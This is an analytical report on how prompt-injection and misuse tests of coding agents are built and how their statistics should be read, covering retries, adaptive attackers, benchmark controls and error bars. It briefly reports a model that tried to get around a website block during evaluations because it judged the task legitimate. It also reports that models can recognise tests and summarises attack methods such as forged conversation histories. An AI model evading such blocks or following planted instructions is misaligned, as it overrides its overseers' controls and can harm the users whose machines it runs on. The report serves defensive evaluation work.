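Halving p doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs for the same chance of success. This helps much more against someone who plants instructions by hand than against someone who has automated the work. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier takes it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One of his readers objected that the research behind this claim concerns a different kind of attack.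 If Schneier is right, p will keep falling without reaching zero, and the number of attempts will always matter.

Even without an attacker, a small failure rate can add up over many tool calls. If an agent had a 0.01% chance of running a destructive command at each call, it would have about a 3% chance of running at least one in a session of 300 calls.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. At temperature zero, repeating an attack in the same context will nearly always produce the same result, so repetition barely raises the chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, raises p with later attempts. The formula also assumes that p is the same everywhere, but in practice it varies widely.

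### Why the average rate misleads

If attacks succeed 1% of the time in each of ten scenarios, 100 attempts at each will breach about six of them. If attacks instead succeed 10% of the time in one scenario and never in the other nine, the average rate is still 1%, but only that one scenario can be breached. It almost certainly will be, usually within the first 20 attempts.

If a tester reported only the 1% average, readers couldn't tell which of the two cases it described. For a given average, the number of breached scenarios is highest when every scenario has the same rate, because repeated successes in one scenario count as only one breach. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore tends to overstate how many scenarios will be breached. The average also understates the danger in the worst scenarios.

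Anthropic's coding test indicates the size of the effect. The attacker, Shade, is an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that uses search, reinforcement learning and human insights to improve its attacks on models. It developed its attacks against earlier models in the 40 scenarios, then attacked the newer ones in the same scenarios. The table gives the results with Anthropic's additional safeguards off. "Thinking" means that the model writes out some reasoning before it acts. The fourth column applies the formula to each overall rate.

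| Model | Thinking | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios breached, if all had the same rate | Scenarios actually breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 27 | 13 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 22 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 40 | 23 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 40 | 38 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29% | 18 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 | On | 0.45% | 24 | 8 |

Attacks on Opus 5 with thinking on succeeded in 0.56% of 8,000 attempts, or about 45 times. If those successes were spread at random over the 40 scenarios, we would expect about 27 scenarios to have at least one. Only 13 did, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. Within those 13 scenarios, the attack worked about 1.7% of the time, three times the overall rate. For Opus 4.8, the overall rate was 7.03%, so we would expect a random spread to include every scenario, but the attack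 succeeded in only 23. It worked about 12% of the time in those, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 17.

Some of this clustering may come from the attacker rather than the model. An attack tool that reuses whatever has just worked will succeed more often in scenarios it has already breached.

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, with thinking on, attackers' success rate per attempt fell by a factor of more than 12, but the number of breached scenarios fell by less than half, from 23 to 13. Opus 5 should therefore be a far harder target for an attacker who gets a single try, but only a somewhat harder one for an attacker who gets 200.

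Even if all 200 attempts on a scenario fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, assuming the attempts are independent. A longer test would therefore probably have breached more than 13 scenarios. Settings can matter too. With thinking off, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in at least 15 of the 17 scenarios where they had all failed with thinking on. Opus 5 did slightly better with thinking off, though a difference that small may well be due to chance.

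A user can retry an openly malicious request in seconds, but how much retrying helps is also uncertain. If each of the 61 requests in Anthropic's Claude Code test had an 11% chance of getting past Opus 5 on every try, about 69% of them would get through at least once in ten tries. If the same few requests always got through and the rest never did, retrying would not help.

### Repeating an attack or trying a different one

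An attacker with many attempts can repeat one attack, hoping the model's random sampling eventually produces a different result, or try a different attack each time. Suppose there are ten attacks to choose from. One works half the time, the other nine never work, and the attacker doesn't know which is which. Picking one at random and repeating it ten times gives about a 10% chance of success, because the attacker has a one in ten chance of picking the attack that works, and ten tries with it almost always succeed at least once. Trying each of the ten once gives a 50% chance, even though the average success rate per attempt is 5% in both cases.

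So a figure for "ten attempts" means little until we know what changed between them.

In January 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, showed that repeating an attack can make it more likely to succeed. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent was given a legitimate task, but the data it read contained instructions for one of five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious script. With one attempt each, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI attempted each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

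Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the success rate by 23 percentage points, from 57% to 80%. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to practically 100%, so about a fifth of the attacks must have been very unlikely to work even when repeated. Both numbers would fit if a fifth of the attacks never worked and the rest worked about 71% of the time, though the real rates were surely more spread out.

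Success rates also varied a good deal between the five tasks. CAISI singles out the malicious script, which had a high success rate and serious consequences, since an attacker who gets a script to run can then launch other attacks. It is also the task most like the ones a coding agent might face. The model is now two years old, so the 57% is weak evidence about current agents, but repetition still raises the failure rate. In the workplace test by Asif and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of forbidden actions rose from 3% with one run to 8% with five. It would have reached 14% if the risk had been a uniform 3%.

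Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark measures the chance that an attacker who tries different attacks finds at least one that works within a given number of attempts. Gray Swan built it with the US and UK governments' AI institutes and several model developers, as a follow-up to the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The version that Anthropic used in July 2026 has 28 new scenarios, covering coding, graphical interfaces and other tools. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the attacks that participants submitted and kept 1,130 that worked well across models.

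Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time against Opus 5 and 38% against Sol. Both models did better than that, though rounding could explain much of the gap for Opus 5. Among the smaller GPT-5.6 models, 15 attempts produced a success 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Anthropic's models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran through their public services, which may include some, so the comparison may favour the competitors.

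The formula becomes less accurate as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100. By then the attacker has already succeeded in most of the easy cases and is using the remaining attempts on the hard ones.

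These three figures fit a simple model in which each attempt succeeds about 7.5% of the time in 63% of the cases and never succeeds in the other 37%. Under that model, the attacker would succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100. Three figures can't establish that the cases fall into two groups, but they make it very hard to believe that attempts have the same success rate in every case.

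The IPI figures also depend on which attacks are in the set. For a September 2026 edition with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, Anthropic reports 0.4% and 4.8% for Opus 5, about twice the July figures. The new material is the most likely reason, but the test procedure also changed, and external testers now have to leave on Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, which can pass a request to an older model.

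Claude Fable 5.1 did best in that edition, with attackers succeeding 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The 1.0% is an average across different uses. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent was operating a graphical interface and 0.3% of the time when it was coding. Roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, so the coding result reflects both models. Anthropic found that attackers succeeded at about the same rate whichever model answered.

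The risk of compromise varies widely among other developers' models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports figures from a newer Gray Swan tracker, which puts the chance of compromise across 15 different attacks at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. For the same average success rate, variation between scenarios can only lower the chance of compromise over 15 attacks, so Nemotron's average rate for a single attack must be at least 17%.

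The attacks in the IPI benchmark are fixed, so its 15 attempts don't represent an attacker who studies each failure and revises the next attempt. Shade is closer to such an attacker because it learns, but it had practised on earlier models. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might well do better than either set of results suggests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure can also be too rare to appear in testing but still occur after release, because a test might contain a thousand queries while the released model answers millions. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

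Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get around this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that exact query. This probability can be far too small to produce a failure in a few runs, but a tester can still measure it by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.

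For n different queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every p is equal. A few risky queries often account for most of the total, so Jones and colleagues focus on those. They ask how high the probability is for the riskiest query in 100, in 1,000 and so on, and whether the pattern continues for more queries than they tested.

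*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* found that the risk from the worst query usually grows predictably with the number of queries. If p is the probability that the riskiest of n queries produces the harmful answer, −log p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. As a made-up example, say p is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase brings it to about 2.7, and another to about 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 runs, even though no query in the 1,000-query test was likely to produce it in a few thousand runs.

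To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both that had only been pretrained. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. For each forecast, they fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries in the small sample and extended it.

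The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This improvement is valuable because forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. But some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of thousands.

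Jones and colleagues point out that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the small set, since only ten of them determine the line. They also assume that the queries people send after release resemble those in the test. An adaptive attacker breaks that assumption by looking for queries that nobody tested.

The method would be harder to use on a coding agent. In a chat, the tester can calculate the probability of one short harmful answer in a single step. An agent may do harm only after dozens of tool calls, each of which depends on the output of earlier commands, so the tester would have to run the whole task many times to estimate the agent's failure rate. Anthropic's coding test used 200 attempts per scenario, which is too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in a million. According to Jones and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that the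 share of test items on which attackers break a model also grows predictably with the number of attempts. This result may be easier to apply because a tester can count that share without knowing any probabilities.

### Many agents and one planted text

For a developer with many users, the expected number of failures matters as much as the chance of at least one. That number is the sum of the failure chances in each run. Suppose 50,000 coding agents each read one planted instruction in a month. If the attacks succeed 0.2% of the time on average, we should expect 100 agents to follow their instruction. At 3.1%, we should expect 1,550.

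These totals depend only on the average failure rate per attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent. Variation between scenarios changes only which users are harmed. The per-attempt rate is therefore the right number to use here, although it is a poor guide to how many scenarios a persistent attacker can breach.

Independence still affects whether the failures are spread out or clustered. If 50,000 different people wrote 50,000 different attacks, the monthly total would stay fairly close to 100. If all the agents read the same text, and most run the same model, they are likely to respond to it in the same way. Most texts might then compromise almost nobody, while an occasional one compromised thousands. An attacker who can test texts on a private copy of the agent has a good chance of finding a dangerous one before posting anything.

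Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks. It describes them as deliberately permissive, because the attacker optimises against the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and each attempt makes detection more likely.

This is a fair reply when the target is a single project, because anyone who filed 200 strange bug reports in one repository would soon attract attention. It also means that 13 out of 40 isn't an estimate of the share of real projects that an attacker could break into. But a failed attack doesn't always raise an alarm. In Nakibly and Babo's test, GPT-5.6 Terra pointed out only 3 of the 43 GitHub attacks that it resisted. If nobody hears about the failures, an attacker can make more attempts.

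The reply also doesn't cover an attacker who doesn't care which target is compromised. Anthropic warns that one text on a public webpage or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it. Its September card gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. Each agent reads the attack once, so no single user would notice repeated attempts, although a provider that monitors many users might. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% for one attempt, a thousand independent readings would produce one success on average, with a 63% chance of at least one.

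## How should a test of these protections be built?

A test of a coding agent should record what the agent did to the machine, run the agent in the same harness its users use, and let the attacker adapt. It also needs controls that show whether the agent refuses legitimate requests and that separate the effect of training from that of the system prompt. These choices can affect the result more than the choice of model does. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operated a graphical interface with thinking on. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded against the same model in 79% of scenarios.

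### What counts as a failure

A test should check the machine as well as the agent's reply, because an agent can decline in words and run the command anyway, or agree to a command that then fails. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) checks both. After each attack, its software looks for altered files, compares settings with clean backups and lists the running programs, then undoes any damage before the next attack. An attack counts as successful if it changed the machine as the attacker wanted, whatever the agent wrote. If the agent agreed but the machine shows no change, the attack counts as attempted. It counts as safely rejected only if the agent neither agreed nor did any damage.

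Ba and colleagues took 25 risky scenarios from RedCode and ran six main models on them. When the user asked for the harmful action directly, 59% of attacks succeeded and 14% were rejections, which leaves about 27% that the agent attempted without success. A tester who treated everything except a rejection as a failure would report 86%, and one who counted only damage would report 59%. The higher figure says more about safety training, because an agent that tried and hit an error did not resist. The lower one says more about the danger to that particular machine. (The most capable models in this experiment were GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, so neither figure describes current agents.)

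Even a rejection may come from the harness rather than the model. OpenCodeInterpreter, one of the two harnesses in the study, scans code before running it, so its rejections include code that the harness blocked. For prompt injection attacks on this harness, Ba and colleagues replaced the model's code with malicious code, and the attacks succeeded 72% to 79% of the time. Because the model had no opportunity to refuse, this is a fair test of the harness's filter but not of safety training.

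Checks of files and programs also miss some kinds of harm. An agent can read a secret or send a copy to a stranger without changing any file, so the tester also needs a log of what the agent read and which network connections it made. Partial execution is harder to score. If an agent copies a credential but runs out of time before sending it, a test that checks only for stolen data will record the run as safe. It is better to record the furthest stage the agent reached, as Saha and colleagues did for malicious programs.

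When software can't check the outcome, testers often ask a language model to judge it, but even a low error rate can greatly distort the results when successful attacks are rare. Suppose attacks succeed in 40 of 8,000 runs, and the judge catches all 40 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 80 runs. The tester will then report a success rate of 1.5% instead of 0.5%. The tester could correct this by reading the roughly 120 flagged runs. Any attacks the judge missed would be harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 7,880 or so, so the tester also has to read a random sample of those.

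Established tests can also contain grading errors. Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading problems in one widely used prompt injection benchmark, and Anthropic warned that its new figures might differ from its previously published ones.

### The agent's surroundings

Ba and colleagues ran their agents in containers, isolated environments where commands take effect. Nakibly and Babo recorded the tool calls that models requested but did not run them. Simulated tools need fewer resources, are safer, and can catch an agent whose first command is malicious. But the tester has to invent everything the agent sees afterwards, which becomes difficult over dozens of steps.

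A test should run the model in the harness that people use. Ba and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in two harnesses. One type of attack gave the agent a forged conversation history in which it had carried out malicious requests and been praised for it. This worked 87% of the time in OpenInterpreter, which passes commands straight to the machine, and 67% of the time in OpenCodeInterpreter. When the user just asked for the harmful action, the gap was only about five percentage points. Attack success rates therefore depend on the harness as well as the model, and Qu and colleagues found the same for overstepping. Outside researchers who don't have a product's system prompt can only approximate it, so their results may not carry over to the product.

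Testers also have to decide whether to turn off safeguards outside the model. In a July 2026 test of agents that use a web browser, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 environments with these safeguards off, and in one of 129 with Anthropic's strongest set on. Turning them off is right for a test of training and system prompts, because otherwise a filter may stop an attack that the model would have obeyed. But Anthropic points out that the product in this test never runs without safeguards, so the figure of 81 comes from a configuration that no customer uses.

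### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary work, and Claude models often suspected one in Siren.

Testers can look for test awareness most directly by reading the model's reasoning, but this catches only what the model writes down. They can also show the model records of tests and of real work and ask how realistic each one looks. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 very consistently rated records of real use inside the company as more realistic than tests, except for one narrow group of tests set in sandboxes. So the model can usually tell the two apart when asked, but it may not do so unprompted while it works.

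Researchers can also find the pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to suspecting a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.8, behaviour changed only moderately. That is fairly reassuring about large failure rates but less so about tiny ones, because an effect that would barely change a 20% failure rate could double a rate of 0.5%.

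Models can behave worse when they suspect a test, although people usually worry that they behave better and make the results too optimistic. While monitoring its own use of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found attempts to get around a block on certain websites during evaluations, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. In one, the model noted that it was getting into evasion but continued because it saw the job as "a legitimate data-retrieval task in an evaluation sandbox". It might have been more careful if it had believed that the block protected somebody.

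Testers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from records of real sessions. The organisers of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed did this for coding. Testers can also compare test results with what monitoring finds in real use. If an agent never deletes files needlessly in tests but users keep complaining that it does, the tests are probably missing something.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

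A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and tests every model in the same way, so it is useful for detecting when a new model has become worse. But the result depends on how the attacks are phrased. Ba and colleagues tried the same harmful actions in different forms and found that attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time when they described the code step by step, but 48.4% of the time when they included the code itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception, with attacks succeeding 90% of the time when a user directly gave it malicious code.

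A larger problem is that the attacks in a fixed set don't change in response to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attackers had success rates above 90% against most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, which matters because an attacker that learns from an automated judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the model.

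Three of the defences worked through the prompt, so they are the most relevant to system prompts. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay particular attention to it, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on that task. In a test with agents that use tools, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded 265 times against the marking method and 178 times against the repetition.

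The third was a prompt that its designers had optimised by computer to stop models from giving harmful answers. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it at least 96% of the time. Across all three defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it. The prompts had apparently made the models resist a particular set of attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

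These rates don't predict how often a coding agent will fail in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, and they did not measure how much effort it took. An operator might reasonably accept a defence that takes an attacker several days to break. The results still show that a rate near zero on a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence of robustness.

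### Why 0% became 7%

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, never hijacked Claude Opus 4.6 in coding tasks, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no additional safeguards. In May, Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 with thinking on in 7.03% of attempts and 57.5% of scenarios. Anthropic's coding agents appear to have become far easier to attack in three months.

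The existing version of Shade, the attacker in these tests, could not find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. The May system card warns readers not to compare its results with those in previous cards.

The scenarios may also have changed. The May test had 40. The February card doesn't include a number, but its scenario percentages are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 scenarios. Even if both tests had 40, they may not have been the same ones.

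We therefore can't tell from the two figures whether Opus 4.8 resists attacks less well than Opus 4.6. We would need a result for Opus 4.6 against the stronger attacker, which the May table doesn't include. If Opus 4.8 was one of the "latest models" that the old attacker couldn't beat, it would have scored about 0% on the old test too, and the whole increase would be due to the new attacker.

The May card allows one fair comparison, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 faced the same attacker in the same scenarios, and the attacker had not practised on either model. With thinking on, the attacker succeeded in 2.34% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8, so a given attempt was about three times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8. The attacker breached nearly the same number of scenarios for each model, 24 for Opus 4.7 and 23 for Opus 4.8.

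Two months later, Anthropic reported 0.56% for Opus 5 and exactly the same figures as before for Opus 4.8, which suggests that the attacker hadn't changed. The drop from 7.03% to 0.56% is therefore much better evidence of improvement than the apparent decline from February to May, although an attacker trained against Opus 5 might raise the 0.56% figure too.

Refusal tests also change between reports. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious requests in Claude Code and helped with 92.12% of permitted ones. In July, it reported 89.42% refusals and 99.82% help for the same model, and attributed such differences to updates to the evaluation. Opus 5 refused 89.00% on the July test, less than half a point below Opus 4.8, but comparing it with the May figure for Opus 4.8 would suggest a drop of six points. A tester who changes a test should therefore rerun it on older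 models, as Anthropic did here.

### Matched legitimate tasks

Every malicious case should have a legitimate counterpart that is as similar to it as possible. If the malicious request is to delete another team's backups, the legitimate one could ask the agent to use the same tools on a similar folder to delete backups the user made an hour ago. An agent that declines both is reacting to the word "delete" rather than to harm.

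A test of prompt injection needs two control runs for each attack. In the first, the agent does the same task without the planted text, which shows whether it would have taken the harmful action anyway. In the second, a harmless, relevant instruction replaces the malicious one, which shows whether the agent ignores all instructions in files.

Without such controls, claims about trade-offs are hard to assess. With safeguards on, the attacker succeeded in 2.09% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.43% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.8 is less robust here but believes it strikes a better balance between robustness and false alarms. That may well be true, but the coding results include no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot check whether false alarms fell.

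### Separating training from the system prompt

When a coding agent refuses a malicious command, the refusal might come from its safety training, a rule in its system prompt, or both. A tester can separate the two effects by running the same cases in four set-ups, with safety training on or off and the rule on or off. The table gives invented results for 100 malicious cases and the 100 legitimate cases paired with them, each run 20 times per set-up.

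| Safety training | Rule in system prompt | Harmful action taken | Legitimate task refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 80% | 1% |
| Off | On | 40% | 3% |
| On | Off | 20% | 3% |
| On | On | 4% | 10% |

Odds give a fairer comparison of the rule's effect with and without training, because a trained model takes fewer harmful actions to begin with. In these made-up results, the rule prevents 40 harmful actions per 100 runs without training and only 16 with it. But it cuts the odds of a harmful action by a factor of six in both cases, from 80:20 to 40:60 without training and from 20:80 to 4:96 with it. In the two-option model of a single choice, at temperature 1, the rule would widen refusal's lead by 1.8 in both cases.

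If the last row showed that the fully protected agent still took the harmful action 12% of the time, the rule would have cut the odds by a factor of less than two, perhaps because it mostly covered cases that training had already dealt with. If the figure were 1%, the factor would be about 25, which could mean that training had made the model better at obeying rules. The last column also matters, because an operator whose agent refuses one legitimate task in ten might prefer to rewrite the rule.

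The tester needs to repeat each case and look at its four rates separately, as well as at the averages. Runs without the rule should have neutral text of about the same length in its place, so that prompt length doesn't affect the comparison. All four set-ups have to keep the tool descriptions, because the agent can't work without them.

Anthropic has published results for parts of this design. In February 2026, it ran 49 malicious and 61 permitted requests in Claude Code, ten times each, with and without two additions to the prompt. One was the Claude Code system prompt with extra instructions, and the other reminded the model to consider whether a file was malicious whenever it read one.

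| Model | Malicious requests refused, without additions | With additions | Permitted requests helped with, without additions | With additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |

The additions made every model refuse more of the malicious requests and help with more of the permitted ones. They also reduced the differences between models. For example, they cut how far Sonnet 4.5 trailed Opus 4.6 from 20 points to less than five.

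The experiment can't show how much each of the two additions helped, because it switched both on together. Anthropic has since removed the file reminder, after concluding that it no longer gave a measurable benefit for any model in Claude Code. This suggests most of the benefit now comes from the system prompt, though the reminder may have helped the models in this table. It is also unclear whether the runs without additions had a shorter system prompt or none.

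All four of these models had safety training, so the experiment covers only the lower half of the design. Anthropic compared versions of Opus 4.8 with different amounts of safety training, but on a different task, the simulated influence campaigns on social media. The "helpful-only" version, with reduced training against harmful behaviour, met 73% of the criteria for success in one campaign and 55% in the other. The fully trained version refused essentially from the start. The effect is very large, but the task involved no coding, and Anthropic did not vary the system prompt. Siren, EVOMAL and SkillShield varied the prompt but not the training, so none of these experiments fills all four rows.

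Developers are in the best position to run the full design, because they have helpful-only versions of their own models. Outside researchers could run it by safety-training an open model. Either group would have to decide what "training off" means. If they removed both the training to refuse and the training to prioritize the system prompt over other text, a rule in the system prompt might look weak only because the model no longer gave it priority. Testing a third version of the model, trained to prioritize instructions but not to refuse, would show how much of the rule's effect depends on each kind of training.

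## How much do the published figures prove?

Published refusal and attack rates can establish large differences between models given the same test, but rarely differences of a few percentage points. Even a well-built test covers only a sample of the requests or attacks that an agent might meet, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the usual practice as "highest number is best", with the top score in bold and often no check on whether its lead could be chance. For example, in its results for the Claude Code misuse test, in which Opus 5 refused 89.00% of malicious requests, Anthropic put the best score in bold and noted below the table that the bolding ignores the margin of error.

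### Why ten runs are not ten cases

The 89.00% depends partly on chance, because the model's response to a prompt varies from run to run and the average depends on which 61 prompts are in the test. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, which reduces the first source of error but not the second, since all 610 runs use the same 61 prompts.

Miller treats the prompts as a sample from a much larger set of possible prompts. The variance of the average score is then

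(B + W/K) / n

where n is the number of prompts and K is the number of runs per prompt. B measures how much the true refusal rate differs between prompts, and W measures how much the result varies between runs of the same prompt. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests.

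For an average refusal rate of 89%, B and W must add up to about 0.098 (0.89 × 0.11). Anthropic doesn't report how much of that is B, so the margin of error could be anywhere in this range:

| How Opus 5 treats the 61 prompts | B | W | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses each one 89% of the time | 0 | 0.098 | ±2.5 points |
| Half of the variation is between prompts | 0.049 | 0.049 | ±5.8 points |
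| Always refuses some and never refuses the others | 0.098 | 0 | ±7.9 points |

In the first case, the 610 runs are as informative as 610 separate prompts. In the last, nine of every ten runs add nothing.

The truth is probably closer to the last case. In Larsen's tests of small chat models, 72% to 82% of requests received the same label all 20 times, so most of the variation was between requests. If Claude models are similar, running each prompt more times would barely narrow the margin of error. In the middle case, increasing the runs per prompt from 10 to 100 would narrow it only from ±5.8 to ±5.6 points, while doubling the number of prompts would narrow it to ±4.1.

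Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. The model might always refuse a prompt that it refuses 60% of the time at temperature 1, so the variation between runs would disappear but the differences between prompts would grow. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, the variance between questions triples. The test would also no longer measure the model at the temperature people use.

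Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. Allowing for the groups made the standard errors 1.1 to 3.05 times as large. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, mistakenly cites the factor of three as coming from repeated runs of the same question. A factor of three is possible there too, since allowing for ten runs per prompt can make the margin of error up to 3.2 times as wide.

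A tester who has the results for each prompt doesn't need to know B and W. Miller's method averages the runs for each prompt and calculates the standard error from the 61 averages. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses a cluster bootstrap on 100 prompts with 100 responses each. The bootstrap draws 100 prompts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to a prompt together. It does this 2,000 times and measures how much the average varies across the draws.

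All of these margins assume that the test prompts are like a random sample of the requests that matter. Someone who only wanted to know how Opus 5 would do on the same 61 prompts next week could use a margin of ±2.5 points or less. But an operator cares about the requests that real users will send, and the 61 prompts are not a random sample of those.

### Is 92.37% better than 89.00%?

Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the same malicious requests, 3.37 points more than Opus 5. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be ±3.3 points, so Sonnet 5's lead would be just barely statistically significant. If each model always refused some prompts and never refused the rest, the margin would be about ±10 points, and the lead would amount to roughly two prompts out of 61, which could easily be chance.

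Miller recommends comparing two models prompt by prompt when both are given the same test. A prompt that succeeds against one model is more likely to succeed against the other, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt removes this shared variation. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of ±10 points would shrink to about ±7. The correlation would have to be above 0.9 for a lead of 3.37 points to exceed the margin. The published table has only totals, so readers can't calculate the actual correlation.

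Reliably detecting such a small gap would take a much larger test. In the all-or-nothing case, a tester would need about 600 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it if the correlation were 0.5, or nearly 1,200 if there were no correlation.

Larger effects are much less likely to be due to chance. In Anthropic's February test of 49 malicious requests, additions to the prompt raised Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate from 63% to 95%. Even under the most pessimistic assumptions, the margin of error on that 32-point gain is about ±15 points.

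### What zero failures show

A model that resisted all 43 of the GitHub attacks could still have a failure rate of about 7%. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser environments. The upper bound for 0 of 129 is 2.3%. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, but these are no more independent than ten runs of one prompt, so they don't justify the 0.23% bound that 1,290 independent attempts would give. The headline also overstates the model's role, because Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on in that test. When they were off, attacks succeeded in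 11 of the 129 environments.

The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable near 0% and 100%. At exactly 100% it gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused 99.67% of 300 election-related requests that broke its policy, with a margin of ±0.66 points, which puts the top of the range above 100%. An exact calculation gives a range from 98.2% to just under 100%, so the failure rate could be as high as 1.8%, nearly double the maximum implied by the published margin. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) contains a warning to authors about error bars that extend to impossible values, and a request to explain how they calculated the bars and which source of variation the bars cover.

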